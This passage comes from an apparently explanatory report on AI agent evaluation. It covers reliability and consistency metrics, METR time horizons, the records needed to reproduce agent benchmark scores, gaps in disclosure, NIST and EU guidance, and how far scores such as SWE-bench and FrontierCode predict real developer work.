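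Rabanser and colleagues also compared results on all 50 of τ-bench's airline tasks with those on the 26 sound ones. On the sound tasks, success rates rose for all agents, and predictability and safety improved for nearly all. Calibration improved most. Consistency and robustness did not improve reliably, possibly because of how they are calculated. An agent graded against a wrong answer key may fail in every run, which counts as perfect consistency. Robustness is a ratio of two success rates, and a wrong key tends to lower both.

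Faulty answer keys do not explain all of the overconfidence. Agents were still overconfident on the 26 tasks that the audits found sound, and that overconfidence must be real unless the audits missed some errors.

### Objections to measuring reliability separately

An agent that always succeeded would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim certainty, but Rabanser and colleagues argue that better models make reliability take care of itself only at that limit. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that unsupervised agents in high-stakes work would need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. Agents still fell short of a lower standard in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026)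 tested these two models and four others on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

The tracker's data partly support both sides. Three agents with success rates between 50% and 53% have outcome consistencies of 0.55, 0.67 and 0.73, so agents with similar middling accuracy can differ considerably in consistency. Among the three agents at 79% to 80%, the range is only 0.81 to 0.87. Consistency seems to vary less among more accurate agents, which fits the objection, but six agents are too few to establish a trend. Discrimination varies at least as much among the three most accurate agents (0.54 to 0.66) as among the other three (0.57 to 0.65).

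Reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, but it could still be improving fast enough. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They expect progress to slow, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Two years of data can't settle whether this forecast is right.

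Another objection is that variation can be useful. Someone who asks an agent for ideas wants different ones each time, and an agent that can try several routes may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and let users leave out the two metrics for action types and order. Leaving them out hardly affects their own results, changing no agent's overall score on the tracker by more than 0.02. Variation in outcomes is harder to defend in most work, since two customers with the same claim should get the same refund.

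A more serious problem is that the study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each. On τ-bench, a single task accounts for almost four percentage points. Hardy and colleagues found that model rankings from a single scaffold are unreliable on GAIA. A model's consistency can also depend on the scaffold, so the tracker's top two agents, at 0.87 and 0.86, could easily swap places with a different one.

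The slow overall gain is better supported, because it appears in models from all three companies and doesn't depend on any one comparison. Rabanser and colleagues also chose their metrics before running the experiments, so they are less likely to have picked ones that fit the conclusion. But two benchmarks can't show that reliability is improving slowly in other kinds of work, such as programming.

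### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR approaches reliability by asking how much easier a task has to be before an agent succeeds more often. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures difficulty by the time a human expert needs for a task, which METR mostly estimates by paying professionals to attempt it. METR then fits a curve to each agent's results, which one can write as

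ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × ln(h₅₀ / t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h₅₀, is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. Putting p = 0.8 into the formula gives an 80% horizon of h₅₀ / 4^(1/β). Both horizons refer to human working time, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

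The table compares the two horizons for three models. The figures for the first two come from a METR report quoted on an online forum in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are METR's first estimates, from February 2026, and are based on a larger set of tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
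| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 14 |

An agent that completes 14-hour tasks half the time may succeed four times in five only on tasks of about an hour. The longer figure, the agent's 50% horizon, is also very uncertain. After METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and the model solved most of them. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

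METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The figures in the table show how sensitive the estimate would be. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 30 seconds, while extending the February curve for Opus 4.6 gives about nine seconds, even though Opus 4.6 is clearly the more capable model. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast, because the trends at 50% and 80% are similar.

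An 80% horizon, like any success rate, can't distinguish the two agents described at the start of this section. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its outcome consistency on these tasks is therefore at least 0.67. Many of its failures could be predicted, but only by someone who had already run the agent on the same task.

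Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty barely rises as the time a task takes humans increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizons of o3 and GPT-5 fall in this range, where a small change in ability can shift the horizon a lot.

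Errors in the human times add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

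When METR updated its measurements in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

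Horizons at 80% success appear much shorter when the tasks come from daily work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. The ratios Naam reports imply about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes for work inside Google. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from scores on a different index, so it is not a METR measurement. It also describes the best models available, which may not be the ones the two companies were using. When Naam matched the models, the estimates from the index were still 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

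## What another team needs to repeat a result

A second team can check a published score only if it can find out how the first team produced it. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe two scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified that were about ten points apart. The teams that reported them had used different scaffolds. One was the official scaffold, but its developers had since moved the version label to different code, so it was hard to tell which version the team had run. After an afternoon spent on the two scores, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi still didn't know which one to cite.

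### The record of an agent run

The table lists what a second team needs and what can go wrong if the first team leaves it out.

| What to record | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot, provider and date | The same name may lead to a different model |
| Scaffold version and any changes to it | The second team tests a different agent |
| Full prompts, temperature, reasoning effort and output limit | A difference in settings looks like a difference in ability |
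| Tools and their versions | The agent sees different results and error messages |
| Container image | Newer software makes a task easier, harder or impossible |
| Limits on memory, processors, time and steps | Runs that finished for one team crash or time out for another |
| Benchmark version and list of tasks | The two scores cover different tasks |
| Grader version, with the model and prompt of any AI judge | The same work gets a different grade |
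| Number of runs, and how the score combines them | Nobody can separate chance from a real difference |
| Trajectories and final states | Nobody can regrade the runs or look for shortcuts |

Testers often identify a container image by a tag such as "latest", which doesn't help another team because the image's maintainers can move the tag to a new image at any time. A digest identifies the exact image, because it is calculated from the image's contents and changes whenever they do. None of the eight agent benchmark papers that Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited gave a digest. The developers of MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions, publish a recipe for building the image, but teams that follow it in different months may get different software. Someone also has to keep a copy of the image, because a digest only identifies it.

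Another team also needs the list of tasks, which is easy to overlook. Running every task in a large benchmark is expensive, so researchers can reasonably test on a subset, but some don't report that they did so or how they chose the tasks.

The way a score combines several runs can hide a large difference in cost. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that two methods with the same accuracy can differ a thousandfold in the number of tokens they use. Dollar figures alone are not enough to compare the methods later, because providers often change their prices. Kapoor and colleagues also found that providers count tokens differently, so testers should record the token counts, the provider and the date of the prices.

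Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose that the scaffold write such details to a small manifest file at the end of every run. Their patches add this to two open-source agents in around 30 lines each. Automatic recording suits the problem because the papers they audited omitted details but did not misstate them. However, their sample manifest has no entry for memory, processors or time limits, and changing resource limits alone shifted a Terminal-Bench score by six points in Anthropic's experiment. It also stores only a hash, another kind of fingerprint, of the system prompt. A second team can use the hash to check a copy of the prompt but can't recover the prompt from it.

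Testers should also record the settings they tried and rejected, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. Suppose a team tries ten equally good prompts, and the standard deviation between benchmark runs is 1.5 points. The best of the ten scores will average about 2.3 points above the agent's true success rate. Another team that reruns only the winning prompt should expect a score about 2.3 points lower, even though the first team reported its result accurately. The network therefore recommends tuning the settings on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another.

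### Why hosted models resist exact repetition

A team that downloads an open-weight model can keep the file and run it again years later. With a hosted model, only the provider has the weights, and customers request the model by name. Some names refer to a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4-0613. Others, such as gpt-4o, are aliases that the provider can switch to a newer build without notice. Two papers that tested "gpt-4o" nine months apart may have tested different models. Recording the date of a run helps identify the build only if the provider publishes a history of its changes. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) had to reconcile names such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" before they could compare published results.

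The same weights can behave differently across services. The network warns that providers may serve the same model with different context lengths or run it at lower numerical precision. Routing between hosts and the load on each server can also change the output.

A provider can also change the interface. When OpenAI removed an option from requests to o3 and o4-mini, several scaffolds stopped working, and Kapoor and colleagues had to repair them. A team that had saved the exact code of such a scaffold would still have to edit it before repeating the test, so its agent would differ slightly from the original.

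Providers eventually withdraw their models. In March 2023, OpenAI gave about three days' notice that it would end public access to its Codex models, although many published experiments depended on them. It then let researchers apply for continued access, but the company still decided who could repeat the work.

A second team therefore can't expect to reproduce a hosted agent's score exactly, but it can check whether its own score falls within the expected range. Suppose two teams each run the same 500 tasks once, and the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points. Their scores should differ by less than 4.2 points in 95 of 100 comparisons. If each team averages three runs, the limit falls to 2.4 points. A larger gap suggests that the setup has changed, and the first team's record is the best place to look for the change.

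The network advises testers to compare early results with scores that the developer or others have published, which can reveal configuration problems such as a faulty message format or too much compression. But the guide recommends doing this on an exploratory set, which it suggests might contain only two to five questions. A model that normally answers 80% of questions correctly would miss at least two of five 26% of the time, so a set this small can reveal only severe faults. Testers who investigate only the results that disagree with the developer's may also overlook errors that happen to produce the expected score.

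### Traces and replay

When nobody can run the same agent again, the logs of the original runs may be the only evidence. Development tools collect them as traces, which break a run into steps called spans. Each model call and tool call has a span, which records its start and end times and links to the step that triggered it. A full trace also holds the inputs and outputs. A full trace of the τ-bench run with the customer Yusuf Rossi would show the call that exchanged the keyboard, the database's reply, and the later failed call for the thermostat.

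OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, defines common names for these details in generative AI systems. The field `gen_ai.request.model` holds the name of the requested model, and `gen_ai.response.model` holds the name of the model that generated the response. If the request used an alias, the response field can show the snapshot behind it, provided the service reports one. Other fields hold the temperature, the token counts and the names of tools. Because the names are shared, a team can use the same program to analyse traces from different scaffolds.

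The conventions make prompts and outputs optional, so a trace can follow them and still be incomplete. A company may have good reason to leave out prompts and outputs, because they can contain private data. A trace without them still shows how long a run took and how many tokens it used, but nobody can use it to regrade the agent's work.

Kapoor and colleagues released the logs behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, so others can look for faults without paying for the runs again. Logs can also contain errors, and the team found critical bugs in the logging software and helped to fix them. The network recommends keeping the logs of both the agent and any AI judge, and labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run. Without labels, a second team could mistake a debugging run for part of the published result.

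Developers can also replay a run from its trace by giving the agent recorded responses instead of live ones. If they replay both the model's outputs and the tools' responses, the run repeats exactly and costs almost nothing. This lets them check whether a new version of the scaffold still turns the same outputs into the same commands. It provides no new evidence about the model, because the model doesn't run during the replay.

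If developers replay only the tools' recorded responses, the model runs again, but changes to websites or databases can't affect the result. This works until the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording. Suppose in a replay of Rossi's run, the agent asks whether he wants to exchange anything else and then exchanges both items in one call, as it should have done the first time. The recording contains no reply to that call, so the replay can't show that the agent succeeded. The replay program could return an error, but the real shop would have accepted the exchange. It could send the call to a live database instead, but that database would lack the effects of any earlier calls that the program had only replayed.

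A replay program can return the wrong reply even to a call that is in the recording. Looking up Rossi's order returns the status "delivered" before the keyboard exchange and "exchange requested" after it. Matching calls by their text alone doesn't distinguish these two lookups, so the program also has to keep track of what the agent has changed.

Agents are likely to leave the recorded path often, because identical runs usually diverge early. A difference in wording doesn't always lead to a different tool call, though. Discarding the replays that leave the path would bias the result, because the remaining runs resemble the original and tend to end the same way. To measure how often an agent succeeds, testers have to restore the starting environment and let the tools respond to whatever the agent does.

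### How much testers and companies disclose

Published results rarely come with this much information. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, covering both plain language models and agents. They checked whether each record included the temperature and output limit and, for agent tests, details such as an evaluation plan and the limits on each run. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. No agent result included the evaluation plan or the limits on each run.

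These figures probably exaggerate how little testers publish. Much of the data came from leaderboards and automatic converters, which can miss details in a paper's appendix. The paper that introduced AgentBench, a set of eight test environments, gives the maximum number of turns in each, and Terminal-Bench publishes its time limits. A figure of 100% therefore probably means that limits aren't recorded with the scores, rather than that nobody states them. Some models also don't let users set a temperature. On the other hand, a record could pass the check without a seed or any description of the hardware, so even the 3.5% that passed may not be repeatable.

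Developers' own reports were the least complete. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The outside evaluators' records included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records included none.

Readers can rarely check a score against a second source either, since 98.2% of the pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Reuel and colleagues did not allow for chance, which matters more on small benchmarks. With the 1.5-point standard deviation typical of SWE-bench Verified, two single runs of the same agent would differ by more than five points about 2% of the time. With only 50 equally variable tasks, they would differ by that much about 46% of the time. Disagreement is therefore common, but the count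 can't be used to tell how much of it comes from different setups.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none. The table shows the average score for eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks for plain language models.

| Information | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
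| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

AgentBench scored highest of the agent benchmarks, at 0.70, partly because its paper counts five ways runs ended. SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, at 0.20. The agent benchmarks' lower average comes from categories other than the extra one for scaffolds, above all cost. Leaving out the scaffold category lowers the average slightly, to 0.36, although Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that this category pulls the average down.

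In this pilot audit, one person scored every paper. For OSWorld and MLE-bench, that person read only the abstract and the code repository, so the audit would have missed any cost figures in the rest of those papers. All eight agent papers date from 2023 or 2024, so they show how little information these benchmarks started with, but not how people report agent scores in 2026.

Many of the early papers also lacked error bars. *FlyAOC* (2026), a test of how well agents maintain databases of fruit-fly research, lists SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld as benchmarks introduced without confidence intervals or significance tests. BrowserGym, which covers several benchmarks for web agents, did report its uncertainty. Zeng and colleagues looked for variance estimates in recent papers and found that the problem remains. Papers also need to state what their error bars measure. The intervals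 in *FlyAOC* account for the choice of genes in the test but not for variation between repeated runs, so a second team can't use them to judge whether its own run agrees with the published result.

Some independent testers publish much more. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* specifies the versions of benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench, describes the testing parameters and prompt templates, and lists the tests the company has retired.

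Companies that sell agents generally disclose less. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public documents on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. They found capability benchmark results for only nine. Four had a system card, or safety report, about the agent itself and not just the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

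Most of these products would be hard to test again even with better reports. Twenty-three of the 30 agents are closed source, so an outside team can't save a copy of the scaffold. HubSpot's agents choose their model automatically, so a customer may not know which model to record. HubSpot says an outside firm tested the product's security, but it has published neither the method nor the findings, so other teams can't repeat the result. Ten agents give users a detailed trace of actions with visible reasoning, and six give only a summary of the reasoning.

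A blank in the index means that Staufer and colleagues found no public information. The company may still have run tests that it keeps private. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments. A year earlier, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar imbalance, with plenty of information about what agents could do and little about their safety. The two editions selected agents by different rules, so comparing their totals can't show whether disclosure has improved.

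### Voluntary guidance

In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide, AI 800-2, on testing language models and agents with automated benchmarks. Its announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, states that consistent practices for reproducibility are "only beginning to emerge". The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It recommends that testers document their settings, quantify the uncertainty, consider publishing the result of each task as well as the average, and limit their claims to what the test supports. It also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, covers the statistics in more depth.

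Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by several of the researchers behind the reliability metrics, asks NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. The draft presents the number of runs per task as a trade-off between cost and precision. The comment also asks NIST to recommend reporting how each task's results vary between runs. It argues that nobody can properly evaluate an agent's safety without transcripts, because a final score doesn't show which rules the agent broke during the run.

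How strongly NIST should push for repeated runs depends on the purpose of the test. A tester who wants only an average success rate may do better to spend the money on more tasks, according to the formulas for standard errors. But any claim about consistency needs several runs per task, because one run can't measure it. The case for saving transcripts is stronger, since even a tester who can afford only one run per task can save the transcript. The main difficulties are removing private data and keeping the benchmark's answers from leaking.

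NIST took comments on its draft until 31 March 2026, and its list of announcements on AI evaluation still showed no final version in early December. In August, the agency added another draft that covers agents. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out its four stages for designing a test around an organisation's own goals. All of this NIST guidance is voluntary.

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) reports that the international network began with a short list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026. According to the more detailed July guide, testers should keep complete logs, including the agent's interactions with its environment, and record the model version, provider, exact code version and all settings. Without these details, the logs may be impossible to interpret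 later.

However, the network leaves agent evaluations outside the guide's scope. It notes that much of the advice applies to them, but that scaffolds, agent reliability and isolated test environments raise further questions. For those, it refers readers to NIST's draft and to independent research, namely an example protocol from METR and the papers by Rabanser and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues. The guide therefore doesn't give testers agreed international rules specific to agents.

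### What EU law requires

The European Union comes closer to a binding rule. Its AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable models, to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the test's design supports its result, and external validity means the result holds outside the test.

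Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show the regulator by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission has been able to enforce those requirements with fines since August 2026. The Act itself doesn't list the records that make an agent test repeatable.

These duties fall on the companies that provide the models. They don't normally apply to a company that builds a scaffold around someone else's model, or to a university that publishes a benchmark score. Under the Code, the detailed safety documentation goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public may get only a summary. A developer could therefore satisfy the regulator that its evaluation is reproducible while other teams still lack the prompts, container images and logs needed to repeat it.

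## Whether benchmark scores predict performance in real work

A reproducible benchmark score doesn't necessarily show how well an agent would do a job. On the flight-delay task, for example, the agents' programs kept only a third of their gains when tested on a later year's flights. Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score predicts results outside the test. A benchmark can have predictive validity for one purpose but not another, because it may rank two agents correctly while greatly overstating how often either would succeed at work.

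Benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work difficult because it is hard to grade. Their tasks come with complete instructions, and the test environment is deleted after grading, so nobody has to maintain the agent's code or repair what it damaged.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The most common specific request was for help understanding existing code (18.2% of prompts), while 12.1% asked for new code. In sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts, and the agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. *SWE-Touch*, which analyses the same data, reports that users changed the code themselves in 59% of sessions. SWE-bench, by contrast, gives the agent one description of a bug, and nobody answers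 questions or edits the files while it works.

A direct test of whether benchmark scores predict performance in real work would compare many agents' scores with their results on the same real work. With only a few agents, the estimate would be very imprecise. If the correlation across five agents were 0.8, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.99. Most of the available evidence therefore addresses the narrower question of how far a score overstates success by some stricter standard.

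### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the 500 tasks. All but 31 of the patches had passed the tests.

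The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They had no automatic checks to run, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%.

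METR's figures imply that about 56% of the agents' attempts passed the tests, while the maintainers would have merged about 21%. After the adjustment, the average gap was 24 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would still not have been merged.

That standard error understates the uncertainty in the gap because METR treated the 68% as exact. The 68% is based on 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which alone could put the gap anywhere between about 18 and 30 points. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a small check of 27 tasks, maintainers would have accepted a failed patch on one. OpenAI's audit found many overly strict tests among the benchmark's hardest problems, so the assumption may be less reliable for those problems.

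Some rejected patches broke a project's style rules, while others damaged unrelated code or didn't fix the bug. The reasons for rejection matter when comparing models. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed on only 51, but maintainers accepted hardly any more patches from Opus 4 than from Sonnet. On many of the tasks that Opus 4 passed and Sonnet failed, Opus 4's code was still not good enough to merge.

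METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would read the reviewer's comments and try again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. The evidence that the gap between test scores and acceptance is growing is weak. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

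### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built its FrontierCode benchmark around the maintainers' standard. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for the original version from their own projects and defined what would make a change acceptable, spending over 40 hours on each task. Cognition reports that the grader's rate of false positives, meaning bad patches that pass, is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's.

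Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains how the next version calculates its main score. Each agent gets five attempts at each of 100 tasks, and each attempt is graded against a weighted list of criteria. An attempt scores zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge, or if the agent looked up the solution online. Other attempts can earn partial credit. If an agent's five attempts scored 0.90, 0.80, 0.75, 0 and 0, its score for the task would be their average, 0.49, although three of the five met every blocking criterion.

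Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, which again grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the company's comparison. If version 2.0 scores attempts as version 1.1 did, this doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 49.1% of the model's changes. The separate pass rate that Cognition reported for version 1.1 is closer to what a project manager would want to know.

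Written criteria make the maintainers' judgement repeatable, which matters because METR's reviewers rejected almost a third of patches that their own projects had once merged. But a fixed list can't include objections that nobody foresaw, and the agent still works alone on a task that someone has prepared. FrontierCode measures code quality better than SWE-bench does, but testing whether its scores predict real merges would require fresh reviews of the same patches.

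### How much agent-written code developers keep

*SWE-chat* is often cited for its finding that only 44.3% of agent-written code survives into users' commits, the saved versions of a project. That figure comes from the first data release in April 2026, which covered about 6,000 sessions. In the September release, which has about three times as many sessions, the figure is 59.4%.

Between the two releases, the number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The later figure comes from a different mix of developers and agents, so the increase doesn't show that agents improved.

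Baumann and colleagues replayed each agent's edits in order, labelled every line the agent wrote, and checked which lines reached the commit. They found that 59.4% did. The agents themselves replaced 8.1% of their lines, and developers deleted another 29.8%. Leaving out the lines that agents replaced raises the survival rate to 65.4%. The study has no matching figure for code that people write, and programmers also discard some of their own work, so it's hard to say whether 59.4% is low.

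The data probably make agents look better than they are, because a session doesn't enter the dataset if the developer abandons everything the agent wrote. A language model rated the recorded sessions' success at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were abandoned and scored zero, the average would fall to 58.6. The developers also chose to publish their logs, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool. Results may differ for large private codebases.

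Code that developers keep is not necessarily good. Developers kept 65.0% of the agents' lines when agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code, compared with 55.9% when people and agents both contributed. But a security scanner found 0.47 new potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the almost fully agent-written commits and 0.15 in the jointly written ones. Developers may have kept more code in the first case because they checked it less carefully.

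### Success rates on delegated research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well agents do the work that the company's researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the results vary greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs models for users, so no single benchmark score could predict both rates.

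In October 2026, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, would succeed half the time on its test tasks of about 12 hours. The models and tasks differ, so comparing these figures can't show exactly how much worse agents do in real work. But they suggest that a long time horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean an agent can take over jobs of the same length in a company.

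An agent's success rate on delegated tasks depends partly on which tasks researchers choose to give it. Suppose an agent succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of programming tasks. If it receives equal numbers of each, its overall success rate is 52%. If researchers learn from experience and make monitoring 80% of the tasks, the overall rate rises to 68% without any change in the agent. The rate could also fall while agents improve, if researchers respond by giving them harder work.

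How OpenAI counts unclear results can matter just as much. The Rundown AI noted that the success charts in the company's September report left out uncertain outcomes. If OpenAI followed the same rule in November, a rate of 46% could come from 100 tasks of which 37 succeeded, 43 failed and 20 had no clear outcome. The true success rate would then be between 37% and 57%. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed human help, so a rate that included assisted successes would be much higher.

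These measurements are good evidence of what work OpenAI's agents could do in OpenAI's own setting. Outsiders can't repeat them because they lack the tasks and the company's internal tools. OpenAI is also assessing its own products.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Measuring the output of a whole organisation avoids having to judge each task. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a project has accepted) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

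Active developers each opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share that reached the product fell from 91% to 85%, so merged output still about doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

He and colleagues estimated AI's contribution by comparing how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. They estimated that AI use had raised output by a factor of about 1.5 by April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, and the data can't show whether AI caused it. The estimate of 1.5 is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

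Developers undo a bad change by submitting another one, called a revert. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4 and pull requests as a whole by about 1.8, but reverts did not increase as a share of all pull requests. The stable share is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, though it doesn't rule out slower damage, such as code that works but is hard to maintain, or defects nobody has noticed.

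Review became much thinner over the same period, which weakens both merging and reverting as measures of quality.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, and found that people reviewed pull requests made with AI less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 level for pull requests made with AI and to 46% for the rest. If maintainers accept changes they would once have questioned, benchmark scores could predict merges better without predicting code quality any better.

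The company's data also allow a rough test of whether benchmark gains carry over to output. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during the study, and the two Opus models had a reputation as large advances in coding. If those advances had directly raised output, developers who used AI should have pulled further ahead of those who didn't. He and colleagues found no significant extra gain for AI users after any of the three releases. This is weak evidence, because only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last release, and the logs don't record which model anyone used. The comparison would also miss any benefit that reached the whole company at once.

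The effect depended more clearly on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in projects created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Similarly, in an earlier METR study, experienced open-source developers working on mature projects in early 2025 took 19% longer with AI. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. Someone who knew only those scores would probably have predicted a speedup.

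### Open-world evaluations

Organisation-wide figures measure what people achieve with agents, but they give little evidence of why an agent fails or how well it would perform without human help. In open-world evaluations, which Kapoor and colleagues described in 2026, testers give an agent a few long tasks in real settings and study each run closely.

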